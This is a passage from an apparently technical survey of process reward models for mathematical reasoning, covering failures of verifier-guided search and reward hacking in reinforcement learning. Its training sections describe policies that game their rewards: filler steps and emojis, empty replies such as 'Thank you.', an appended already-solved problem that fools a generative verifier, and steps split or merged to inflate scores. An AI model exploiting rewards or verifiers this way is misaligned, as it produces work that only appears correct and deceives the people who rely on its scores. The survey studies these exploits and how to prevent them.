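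The effect depended on difficulty. The group sorted the problems into five levels by how well the policy did on them. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently did better than best-of-N. On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

They think this happens because the PRM is mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies any irrelevant features it rewards. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. Lookahead search, the most thorough method, generally did worst, which they also attribute to exploitation. But by their count, looking $k$ steps ahead takes $k+1$ times as much computation, so lookahead search had fewer candidates for the same budget.

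The source of the labels mattered too. The group first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N exploited it easily. Like Shao and colleagues, they suspect that a mismatch between policies caused this, and they switched to labels from PaLM 2's own rollouts.

One remedy is to search only where search helps. Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each difficulty level and roughly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the samples (16 instead of 64). That comparison excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem. The PRM also remains just as easy to exploit, so search can still lower accuracy on a problem placed in the wrong level.

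### Viable prefixes that the search discards

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. With one finished solution per problem, PRM-guided beam search on GSM8K was over 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling. It had lost that lead by 16 solutions, and at 32 it was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on MATH.

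The search lost even though it generated much more text, writing eight candidates for every path it kept. However, varied solutions tend to raise coverage, and the solutions from one beam search often share much of their reasoning. Someone who needs a single answer also has to pick the correct solution out of the 32, and coverage does not measure that step.

This difference in measures may explain an apparent conflict with Snell and colleagues, who saw the damage on easy problems. In Yu and colleagues' results for one policy, the PRM-guided search trailed by 11.6 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 43.8 on the second hardest. On an easy problem, almost any 32 attempts will include a correct one, so coverage can't fall much.

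The group examined failed searches guided by a value model trained on final answers alone. They ran 4 or 16 rollouts from each candidate and treated it as viable if any rollout succeeded. In 77% to 89% of the failures, there was a step where the policy wrote viable candidates but the search kept none of them. The other failures came from steps where the policy wrote no viable candidate. Wrong selections were most common where few of the candidates were viable.

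The group also looked at the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one viable candidate, but the number of problems where the scorer kept a viable one rose only slightly and sometimes fell.

Yu and colleagues therefore tried relying less on the scores. They sampled eight of the 64 candidates at random, with weights proportional to $e^{v/T}$, where $v$ is the candidate's score, instead of keeping the top eight. At $T = 10$, a score of 1 gets only about 11% more weight than a score of 0, so the choice is almost uniform. Sampling at this temperature still kept a viable prefix more often than ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on problems from difficulty levels that were missing from the training data. On GSM8K, no temperature improved on ranking by more than 2 points.

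These figures measure successful selections, not solved problems. A viable prefix among eight survivors helps only if the search completes it and the scorer then ranks the result above the others. The group's other remedy was to complete each candidate with one rollout and score the finished solution. This gained less than 2 points on GSM8K and MATH, and the rollouts added compute for every candidate.

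Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer across 23 sets of problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and the PRM made for it, best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the two versions of beam search 71.8% and 71.9%, and MCTS 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, so the extra computation brought no measurable improvement. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so a better scorer could have raised best-of-8 accuracy by up to about 7 points.

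Two further results suggest that following the PRM more closely does not help. When the search kept only one prefix at a time, average accuracy was 71.6% with 6 candidates and 71.2% with 20. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix in the tree, reached only 46% to 48%, though it also finished fewer solutions than the other methods.

The PRM's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the answer near the end of a solution, and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM judges early steps less reliably, but even a perfect estimate of value would correlate less with the outcome early on, because the policy's remaining steps may go right or wrong. Either way, beam search makes its first cuts using the scores that predict the outcome least well. The correlation near the end is better evidence of error in the PRM, because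 a perfect score would approach a correlation of 1 there. The PRM's scores were even less reliable on problems outside GSM8K and MATH, the two sets it was trained on.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a search that keeps only the highest-scoring prefix at each step. Each score is the true value plus a systematic error and random noise, which is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and independent across candidates. The highest-scoring candidate is likely to have a large positive error, and larger pools tend to contain larger errors.

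Suppose there are $N^{\star}$ viable candidates and $N^{-}$ non-viable ones. Let $\gamma$ be the largest lead of any viable candidate over any non-viable one, before noise and in units of $\sigma$. The probability that the search picks a non-viable candidate is then at least

$$\max_a\; \Phi(a)^{N^{\star}}\left[1-\Phi(a+\gamma)^{N^{-}}\right]$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. The first factor is the probability that every viable candidate has an error below $a$, and the second is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate has an error above $a + \gamma$. If both happen, a non-viable candidate wins.

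With $\gamma = 2$, one viable candidate and seven non-viable ones, the bound is highest near $a = -0.7$. The viable candidate's error is below $-0.7$ with probability 0.24, and at least one of the seven others has an error above 1.3 with probability 0.51, so the search fails at least 12% of the time. For three pools, the table gives this bound, the exact failure rate if every viable candidate leads every non-viable one by exactly $2\sigma$, and the bound for a ten-step solution with the same mix of candidates at every step.

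| Viable | Non-viable | Failure in one step, lower bound | Failure in one step, exact | Failure within ten steps, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 63 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 more than triples the bound if all the new ones are non-viable. But if the number of viable candidates also grows from one to eight, the bound falls to 0.02, because a non-viable candidate then has to beat the highest-scoring of eight viable ones instead of only one.

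So independent noise does not explain why wider searches get worse. If the policy samples candidates independently, the number of viable ones should grow in proportion to the pool. In the two-level case behind the exact figures, a higher score is always stronger evidence that a prefix is viable, and a larger pool has a higher top score on average, so widening a single selection always makes a viable choice more likely. A wider pool is also more likely to contain a viable candidate. If 1% of continuations are viable, a pool of 8 has none 92% of the time, compared with 53% for a pool of 64.

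Accuracy falls only if viable prefixes stay scarce as the pool grows, or if the errors are not independent normal noise. Both are plausible in a tree. After a few steps, all the candidates descend from a handful of survivors, and if those survivors are non-viable, so are all their descendants. If the PRM overrates an approach, it probably overrates every prefix that uses it. For whole responses, Gao and colleagues also needed more than independent noise to make the gold score fall.

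Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on pool size from the same mechanism. They assume one correct candidate with a true lead of $\Delta$ over $n-1$ wrong ones. The best of the wrong scores benefits from an upward bias of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, which cancels the lead when the pool reaches

$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

A lead of $2\sigma$ gives a limit of about 8 candidates, and a lead of $3\sigma$ gives about 91. A somewhat more accurate PRM can therefore support a much wider search.

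Dalal and colleagues' model does not imply that search does harm beyond this limit, although they expect it to. With 64 candidates and a lead of $2\sigma$, the exact failure rate in the table is 0.62, so search still finds the one correct candidate 38% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random choice. The formula gives the point at which the best wrong candidate can be expected to outscore the correct one, and the scores remain useful well beyond it.

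Their experiments confirm that the quality of the scorer matters. On 5,975 questions in ten subjects, they ran beam searches that kept one to four prefixes, with up to 16 candidates per step, scored either by each model's own confidence or by a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. With confidence scores, going from one prefix to four left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 percentage points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the PRM, it raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. If this PRM starts to do harm at some width, that width must be greater than four, which the group lacked the resources to test.

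### Repeated selection and backtracking

If the search keeps only one prefix and that prefix is non-viable, no later step can make the solution correct. The risk therefore accumulates, so in the table, a risk of at least 12% per step becomes at least 73% over ten steps.

Keeping several prefixes helps, because the search then fails only if all of them are non-viable. When one candidate in 64 is viable, keeping four prefixes reduces Joo and Klabjan's lower bound on the chance of failure at a single step from 39% to 21%. A search with ten such steps still fails at least 91% of the time. Real searches have better odds at steps where more than one candidate in 64 is viable.

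Small systematic errors can also build up without any single bad decision. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which every text made of the letters a and b is valid and should be equally likely. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a. A sampler using these estimates then writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is barely noticeable in 100 letters. In 10,000 letters, it produces about 240 too many a's, nearly five standard deviations above the correct average, so almost nothing the sampler writes looks like a typical valid text.

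VGB counters errors in the step score by letting the search undo steps. At each move it either adds a step or deletes the latest one, with probabilities that depend on the policy and the estimated values. If the scores of finished texts are correct, VGB produces each text with the right frequency in the long run, even if the intermediate scores are wrong. A mistake often shows up in the value estimate only one step later, and a search that can go back can still undo it.

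VGB did better than simpler samplers at writing balanced brackets and test cases for Python programs. In both tasks, as in the theory, the goal is to match a whole distribution of outputs, whereas a mathematics problem needs only one correct answer. Without an answer key, the score of the finished solution is also an estimate, and backtracking cannot correct errors in it.

### Errors shared by similar prefixes

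The candidates in a search are often nearly the same. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar in meaning continuations of the same prefix were during beam search on GSM8K. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. The paper's method saves compute by expanding fewer candidates when they resemble each other. The similarity also means that a PRM's errors on these candidates are unlikely to be independent, since a PRM that scores one continuation too high will probably do the same for its near-copies. The paper did not measure these errors.

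Joo and Klabjan's *maximin* search takes shared errors into account. At each step it chooses the set of $m$ prefixes that maximises

$$\sum_i q_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}}$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the search keeps prefix $i$ and 0 otherwise, $s_i$ is its PRM score, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of prefixes $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1. The constant $B$ sets how large the PRM's errors might be. The group proves that the second term is the largest total error the chosen set can have, provided that similar prefixes have similar errors. For two identical prefixes the term is $2B$, because both may be wrong in the same way. For two unrelated ones it is only $1.41B$.

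Suppose the search has to keep two of three prefixes. A and B score 0.90 and 0.88 and are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95. C scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.20 to each of them. With $B = 0.3$, the two best pairs get

$$\text{A and B: } 1.78 - 0.3\sqrt{3.9} = 1.19 \qquad\qquad \text{A and C: } 1.70 - 0.3\sqrt{2.4} = 1.24$$

so the search keeps A and C. Ordinary beam search would keep A and B, and if the PRM had overrated their shared approach, it would lose both.

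Joo and Klabjan tested this with two policies of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, four sets of problems, and budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. Maximin search had the best or tied-best result in 14 of the 16 combinations and added only about 0.3% to the running time at the smaller budget. They report an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, but averaging the gains in their main results table gives a lower range, 3% to 28%.

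Most of the improvement comes from two AIME competition sets with 30 problems each. The largest relative gain there, from 4.4% to 8.9%, is little more than one extra problem solved. On GSM8K and MATH500, which are much larger, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. Maximin search also beat best-of-N on MATH500 in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, while ordinary beam search beat it in only one.

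The group also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy by 12.7% for ordinary beam search and by 1.4% for maximin search. Because the noise was independent for each score, the test provides little evidence about the shared errors that the penalty is meant to guard against.

Choosing $B$ is another weak point. The theory requires a limit on the PRM's errors, but that limit is unknown for a new problem, so the method estimates $B$ from how much the scores vary within each solution. A consistently wrong PRM would give steady scores, so the penalty would be small. Spreading the beam over different approaches also does not help if the PRM overrates several of them, or if it scores the only viable prefix far below the rest.

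### Rare wrong answers

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sampled repeatedly from two policies on MATH500 and used reward models to choose among the solutions. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answer changed from right to wrong more often than under a majority vote. For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong solution gave an answer that appeared fewer than five times among the samples, and wrong answers that appeared often seldom had the top score.

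The group's explanation is that rare answers come from unusual solutions, which the reward model did not see in training. Rare answers might also get the top score because there are so many of them. If a question has one wrong answer that appears five times and forty that appear once each, one of the forty would usually score highest even if the errors were purely random. But the group also found that best-of-N got worse at higher sampling temperatures, which produce more unusual text, while majority voting did not get worse until the temperature was very high. On easy questions, best-of-N was also less accurate than majority voting, consistent with what Snell and colleagues saw in beam search.

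Their remedy, CRISP, works in rounds. The policy writes a batch of complete solutions, and CRISP groups them by final answer and adds up the scores in each group. A single overrated solution's score is then weighed against the combined score of every solution that reached a more common answer. If nearly all the solutions agree, CRISP stops and returns the most common answer, so the reward model doesn't affect the result on the easiest questions. Otherwise, it takes the opening steps of high-scoring solutions in the leading groups and has the policy continue from them in the next round.

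| Method, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-N with PRM | 61% | 62% |
| Best-of-N with PRM, scores added up by answer | 60% | 62% |
| Beam search | 73% | 56% |
| MCTS with PRM | 71% | 57% |
| CRISP with PRM | 76% | 67% |
| CRISP with outcome reward model | 70% | 49% |

Adding up the scores for each answer made almost no difference to best-of-N with the PRM, so most of CRISP's advantage must come from the later rounds or the early stopping. CRISP also took about a third as long as beam search.

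CRISP still depends on its scorer. With Llama and an outcome reward model, it was 8 points less accurate than a majority vote, which needs no scorer. It can also reinforce a common mistake, because the scores for a wrong answer that the policy frequently gives often add up to a large total. It needs final answers that a program can compare, which rules out written proofs and other open-ended work. On mathematics, models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length without a separate scorer, remained 9 to 20 points ahead of CRISP with the same base models.

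### Estimating when a score is unreliable

If a PRM is least accurate on unfamiliar steps, a search could try to identify those steps and give their scores less weight. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) runs the PRM several times on the same step, switching off different random parts of its network each time, and measures how much the score varies. In one MATH example, the PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. The standard deviation was 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would give 0.67 and 0.73, which ranks the correct step higher.

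On a sample of 50 MATH500 problems, the scores varied more when the solutions came from a policy unlike the one that generated the PRM's training data. The group's search rechecks promising but uncertain candidates and uses a trained controller to divide the budget. The group reports higher accuracy than other search methods on MATH500 and AIME 2024.

Their theory is less convincing than these results. They prove that expected success declines in proportion to the number of steps if the search ignores uncertainty, and more slowly if it averages a growing number of PRM runs. The second result assumes that the average score is correct. But a PRM that overrates an unfamiliar kind of step may do so in every run, and averaging would not correct the error. The rule in the proof also adds a bonus for uncertainty, but the bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it cannot change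 which one the search selects.

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, estimate the uncertainty of a language model that writes out its judgment of each reasoning step. The judge checks a step ten times, and the method computes the entropy of the verdicts, which is low if the checks agree and highest if they split evenly. On 1,152 steps from PRM800K, the entropy separated the judge's correct verdicts from its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. This was the best result among the methods tested, but the method would still miss many errors, and ten written checks per step take a lot of computation in a search. The method also cannot detect a mistake that the judge makes every time.

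Ye and colleagues used fixed solutions, which no search had selected for their high scores. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested an uncertainty estimate inside a search. It trained a second model to predict when the PRM would be wrong and had the search write more candidates where that model's uncertainty was high. The second model did well on held-out data similar to its training data. But in the search, with instruction-tuned policies, the method only matched ordinary beam search. With policies trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, it did worse, and the gap grew with the budget.

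The paper argues that search leads to steps unlike the training data of either model, so the uncertainty estimate fails where the PRM does. Song and colleagues may have gotten better results because they estimated uncertainty differently, or because they rechecked doubtful candidates instead of generating more. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same policies and PRM.

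## How training exploits a learned step reward, and how to limit it

Reinforcement learning can exploit errors in a step score more than search can, because it changes the policy that writes the steps. A search can exploit an overrated step only if the policy writes one, and doing so doesn't change what the policy writes for the next question. Training makes the policy more likely to write such steps again, on the same problem and on others.

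### How far training can move a policy

Best-of-64 can make a solution at most 64 times as likely as it was under the original policy. Training has no such limit. It usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the policy before training:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The policy that maximises this expression gives each solution $y$ a probability proportional to

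$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two solutions are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model overrates one by one point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the overrated solution is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other at the optimum. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but some of the experiments below used a penalty a hundred times smaller or none at all.

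Training also combines step scores differently from search. Searches commonly use the last score, the lowest score or the product, none of which rises just because a solution has more steps. Reinforcement learning usually adds the scores, so if they are positive, the total grows with every step. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at selection and search, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. They add that outcome rewards can do better there and that PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking, which they link to PRMs' noisier scores.

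### Empty steps that earn reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct as the policy using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The main reward, which they call the success reward, was a check of the final answer. The PRM was trained on *Math-Shepherd*-style hard labels, with 8 rollouts per step.

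With the success reward alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding the PRM's step scores reduced accuracy to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training data, and later passes made it worse. Adding an outcome reward model instead of the PRM barely changed accuracy, probably because the answer check already gave the same information more accurately.

The policy had learned to write many short steps. In one solution to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the first five steps were headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", with no calculation under them. The PRM scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The solution's total reward was 146 points, while a correct answer was worth 5.

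Low scores did not stop this, because even a low score adds to the total. Suppose one solution has five useful steps that score 0.9 each, and another has the same five steps followed by fifty filler steps that score 0.2 each. The first totals 4.5, and the filler adds 10 to bring the second to 14.5. Even if the first solution gets 5 points for a correct answer and the second gets none, the second still scores higher, 14.5 to 9.5.

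Penalising length doesn't reliably solve the problem. A penalty of 0.1 per step would still leave a net gain of 0.1 for each filler step, and a penalty large enough to remove that gain would also discourage necessary steps. Dividing the total by the number of steps discourages low-scoring filler, but repeating a sentence that scores 0.95 raises an average of 0.9. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of rule by padding a real solution in several ways, and found that both could score the padded version higher. They also tried normalising the step scores, which delayed the damage, but accuracy still fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

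### Clipping scores and taking differences

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two repairs that limit the total. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and removes anything above zero. If $s_k$ is the PRM's score after step $k$, the reward is

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, each useful step in the example gets 0 and each filler step gets −0.6, so the totals are 0 and −30. No step can receive a positive reward, however good it is, so the policy can increase its total reward only by avoiding bad steps.

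*Delta* subtracts the next step's score. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no step reward because the success reward already covers it. The scores in between cancel, so the total is the first step's score (0.9 for both solutions), and filler can't raise it.

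A progress reward does the reverse and subtracts the *previous* score. It would charge the padded solution 0.7 when the score drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Delta pays 0.7 to the last useful step at the same point, precisely because a worse step follows. That looks perverse, but training adds up the rewards from each step onwards, which gives very different results for the two rules:

$$\text{progress: } \sum_{i=k}^{K}(s_i - s_{i-1}) = s_K - s_{k-1} \qquad\qquad \text{Delta: } \sum_{i=k}^{K} r_i = s_k \quad (k<K)$$

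When progress rewards are summed in this way, the step's own score drops out, and $s_{k-1}$ cancels out of the average gradient. Delta keeps the step's own score and drops the later ones. Delta therefore lets the PRM's score for each step influence training, but it also passes on the PRM's errors. If the PRM overrates a step by 0.3, that step gets 0.3 too much credit, and the shaping theorem does not prevent this.

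Delta also slightly rewards starting another line after the solution is finished, because text in the last step receives only the success reward, while text in any earlier step also receives that step's score. Clipping the scores before applying Delta makes this bonus zero or negative, which may be why the combination gave the best result.

| Reward added to the success reward | Accuracy on MATH |
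|---|---|
| None | 30.6% |
| Raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

The combination prevented the collapse, but it beat the success reward alone by less than one percentage point, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems. When the group repeated this comparison with five other policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, four gained 0.2 to 0.7 points and one lost 0.4. When the policies sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, the combination improved all six by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

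Some headline improvements are much larger because they are measured against the untrained policy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, rose from 52.8% to 81.2% on sampled answers, but training with the success reward alone raised it to 80.0%.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should rate a solution by its lowest step score, as best-of-N often does, and blame the sum for most of the reward hacking that PRMs cause. Their method, PURE, bases the reward on the worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

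$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The worst step and everything that led to it share its score, and later steps get nothing. PURE implements this without changing the rest of the training code, by reweighting each score before the usual sum:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Lower scores get larger weights. As $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step, and the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onwards becomes $G_t$. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the example solution with five useful steps totals 0.9 and the padded one totals 0.20.

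| Rule | Five useful steps | The same, plus fifty filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.8 | 0 | −30 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 MATH problems. With the ordinary sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five sets of competition-level problems had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, training was stable for at least 200 steps. The table shows the averages for each policy.

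| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer check | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM, minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM, minimum, with answer checks on 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as the answer check, and reached the same accuracy on MATH500 with about 30% as many training steps. Training steps measure only part of the resources used, because they leave out the computation for scoring and the human labels in PRM800K.

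Adding answer checks to a tenth of the problems gave the best average for all three policies. The largest average gain over the answer check, 5.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less impressive than it looks because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set that appears to contain just 40 problems. The other two policies gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, spread over more of the test sets.

All these scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they don't show what happened later. When the PRM supplied the only reward, every run eventually led to reward hacking. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this happened at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The minimum delayed the hacking, and the answer checks on 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented it throughout the reported run.

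### From padded answers to empty ones

Cheng and colleagues list three kinds of reward hacking, but only the first comes from summing step rewards. In the first kind, the policy described how it would approach a problem but never solved it. Their PRM gave high scores to the opening analysis of the question and low scores to calculations with errors, so training on the sum made the analysis more likely and the calculations less likely. Training on the minimum instead made every step of such a solution less likely, and the first wrong step most of all.

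In the second case, the policy put its whole solution into one very long step. This defeated the purpose of step scores, because a PRM cannot locate an error within a single step. The cause was how training subtracted the baseline, an average reward that is removed so that only better-than-average solutions become more likely. An early version subtracted it once per step, so a ten-step solution lost ten times as much as a one-step solution. Subtracting the baseline per token fixed the problem.

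The third kind of reward hacking persisted even when a reply was scored by its lowest step reward. The policy replied with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. With no other steps to lower it, the minimum was high too. Taking the minimum removes the benefit of adding fifty filler steps, but it doesn't penalize a reply with no content. The group considers this problem unavoidable with PRMs of the usual design. Checking the final answer solves it, because these replies never contain the correct one.

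Answer checks can also cause problems. In another run, the group doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards and combined them with answer checks. For 360 training steps, long and repetitive solutions appeared only among the wrong answers. At step 361, the policy produced some that contained the correct answer. These passed the answer check, and the PRM did not penalize them because its training data contained nothing similar. Training collapsed at step 365. Each step updated the policy once, so the repetition spread within about five updates.

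The group then tried giving no reward to correct answers that were too repetitive, as measured by a program that compared the text with later parts of itself. This hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program didn't detect. The run used doubled PRM rewards, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise at ordinary settings.

### Exploits against a verifier that writes

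A generative verifier processes the whole solution before giving a verdict, so it should detect that "Thank you." does not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues recommend such verifiers for this reason. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 14-billion-parameter generative verifier and found that the policy exploited it in other ways.

In the most damaging exploit, the policy followed its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved, together with the solution. The verifier judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The group stopped this with a format rule that gives a solution no reward unless it contains exactly one marked answer with nothing after it.

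Rewarding individual steps created two further exploits, in opposite directions. One version of the reward combined the verifier's final verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0, with the share of steps it marked correct:

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct. A solution with one wrong step out of five gets 0.32 if the verdict is negative. If the policy splits each of the four correct steps into five trivial ones, 20 of 21 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.38, although the reasoning has not improved. The policy learned to do this, and this reward gave the worst accuracy of the four the group compared. Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps. The policy then wrote the whole solution as one step, to get a reward of 1 instead of a fraction for each of several steps.

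The group's main result came from a simpler reward, based only on the verifier's final verdict and the format rule. With this reward, the policy averaged 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% when a program checked the answers. The verifier had to write out its reasoning, since the policy averaged only 44.1% when the verifier marked the steps without explanation. This supports step-by-step checking more than it supports dense rewards, because the policy received one number per solution.

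A separate comparison on three of the six sets does suggest that step verdicts can help. The best method, *selective advantage*, starts from the credit that the whole solution earned. It then removes credit from any step that the verifier marked wrong in a better-than-average solution, and removes blame from any step marked correct in a worse-than-average one. It scored 44.0%, against 41.1% for the final verdict alone and 38% for answer checking. The method also needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one the policy wrote such long solutions that the verifier missed most of the errors, leaving almost nothing to correct.

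Agreement between solutions was a worse substitute for an answer key. The group tried rewarding the policy for giving the most common answer among 16 attempts. At first, the policy was about as accurate as one trained with answer checking, but after 150 training steps its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Rewards that change along with the policy

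All the scorers so far stayed fixed while the policy changed. A fixed PRM has to judge text that looks less and less like its training data, and relabelling new steps in every round would cost too much. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that keeps the PRM up to date using only the final-answer labels that training already produces.

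The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and its reward for a token is how much more likely it finds that token than a fixed reference model does:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\beta$ only sets the scale of the reward. With the published $\beta$ of 0.05, if the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.3, the token earns +0.035 when $\pi_\phi$ gives it 0.6 and −0.055 when $\pi_\phi$ gives it 0.1.

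The rewards of all the tokens add up to a score for the whole solution, $r_\phi(y)$. Training turns this score into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$ and compares it with the outcome $r_o$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss for one solution is

$$-\,r_o \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1-r_o)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\bigr)$$

Minimising this loss makes correct solutions more likely under $\pi_\phi$ and wrong ones less likely. Tokens that occur mainly in correct solutions therefore earn positive rewards, without anyone having to label steps or decide where they end. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels brought no further improvement.

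In each round of PRIME, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers or runs tests on the code. A filter removes problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy. The implicit PRM scores the remaining solutions and then learns from their outcomes. The training algorithm then updates the policy using both the token rewards and the outcome reward. *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, the model card of the resulting model, also describes this update.

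After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.0% on seven sets of mathematics and programming problems with PRIME, and 36.9% with the outcome reward alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps that the outcome reward alone needed. Updating the second model increased the time per step from 531 to 680 seconds, so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time.

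Keeping the PRM up to date was essential. Cui and colleagues measured a PRM's accuracy by how often it scored a correct solution above a wrong one. A PRM trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then frozen was highly accurate at first, but steadily less so as the policy changed. PRMs that kept learning became more accurate. The best one started as a copy of the policy and initially gave every token a reward of zero. The researchers suggest it outperformed the pretrained PRM because it had learned only from the current policy's solutions.

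PRIME needs an answer key or a set of tests for every training problem, while PURE's best runs needed answers for only a tenth of them. PRIME therefore gives up one advantage of a learned score, which can extend training to problems nobody has solved. It also needs a reference model and fresh solutions from the current policy, and the filter has to leave a reasonable balance of right and wrong answers.

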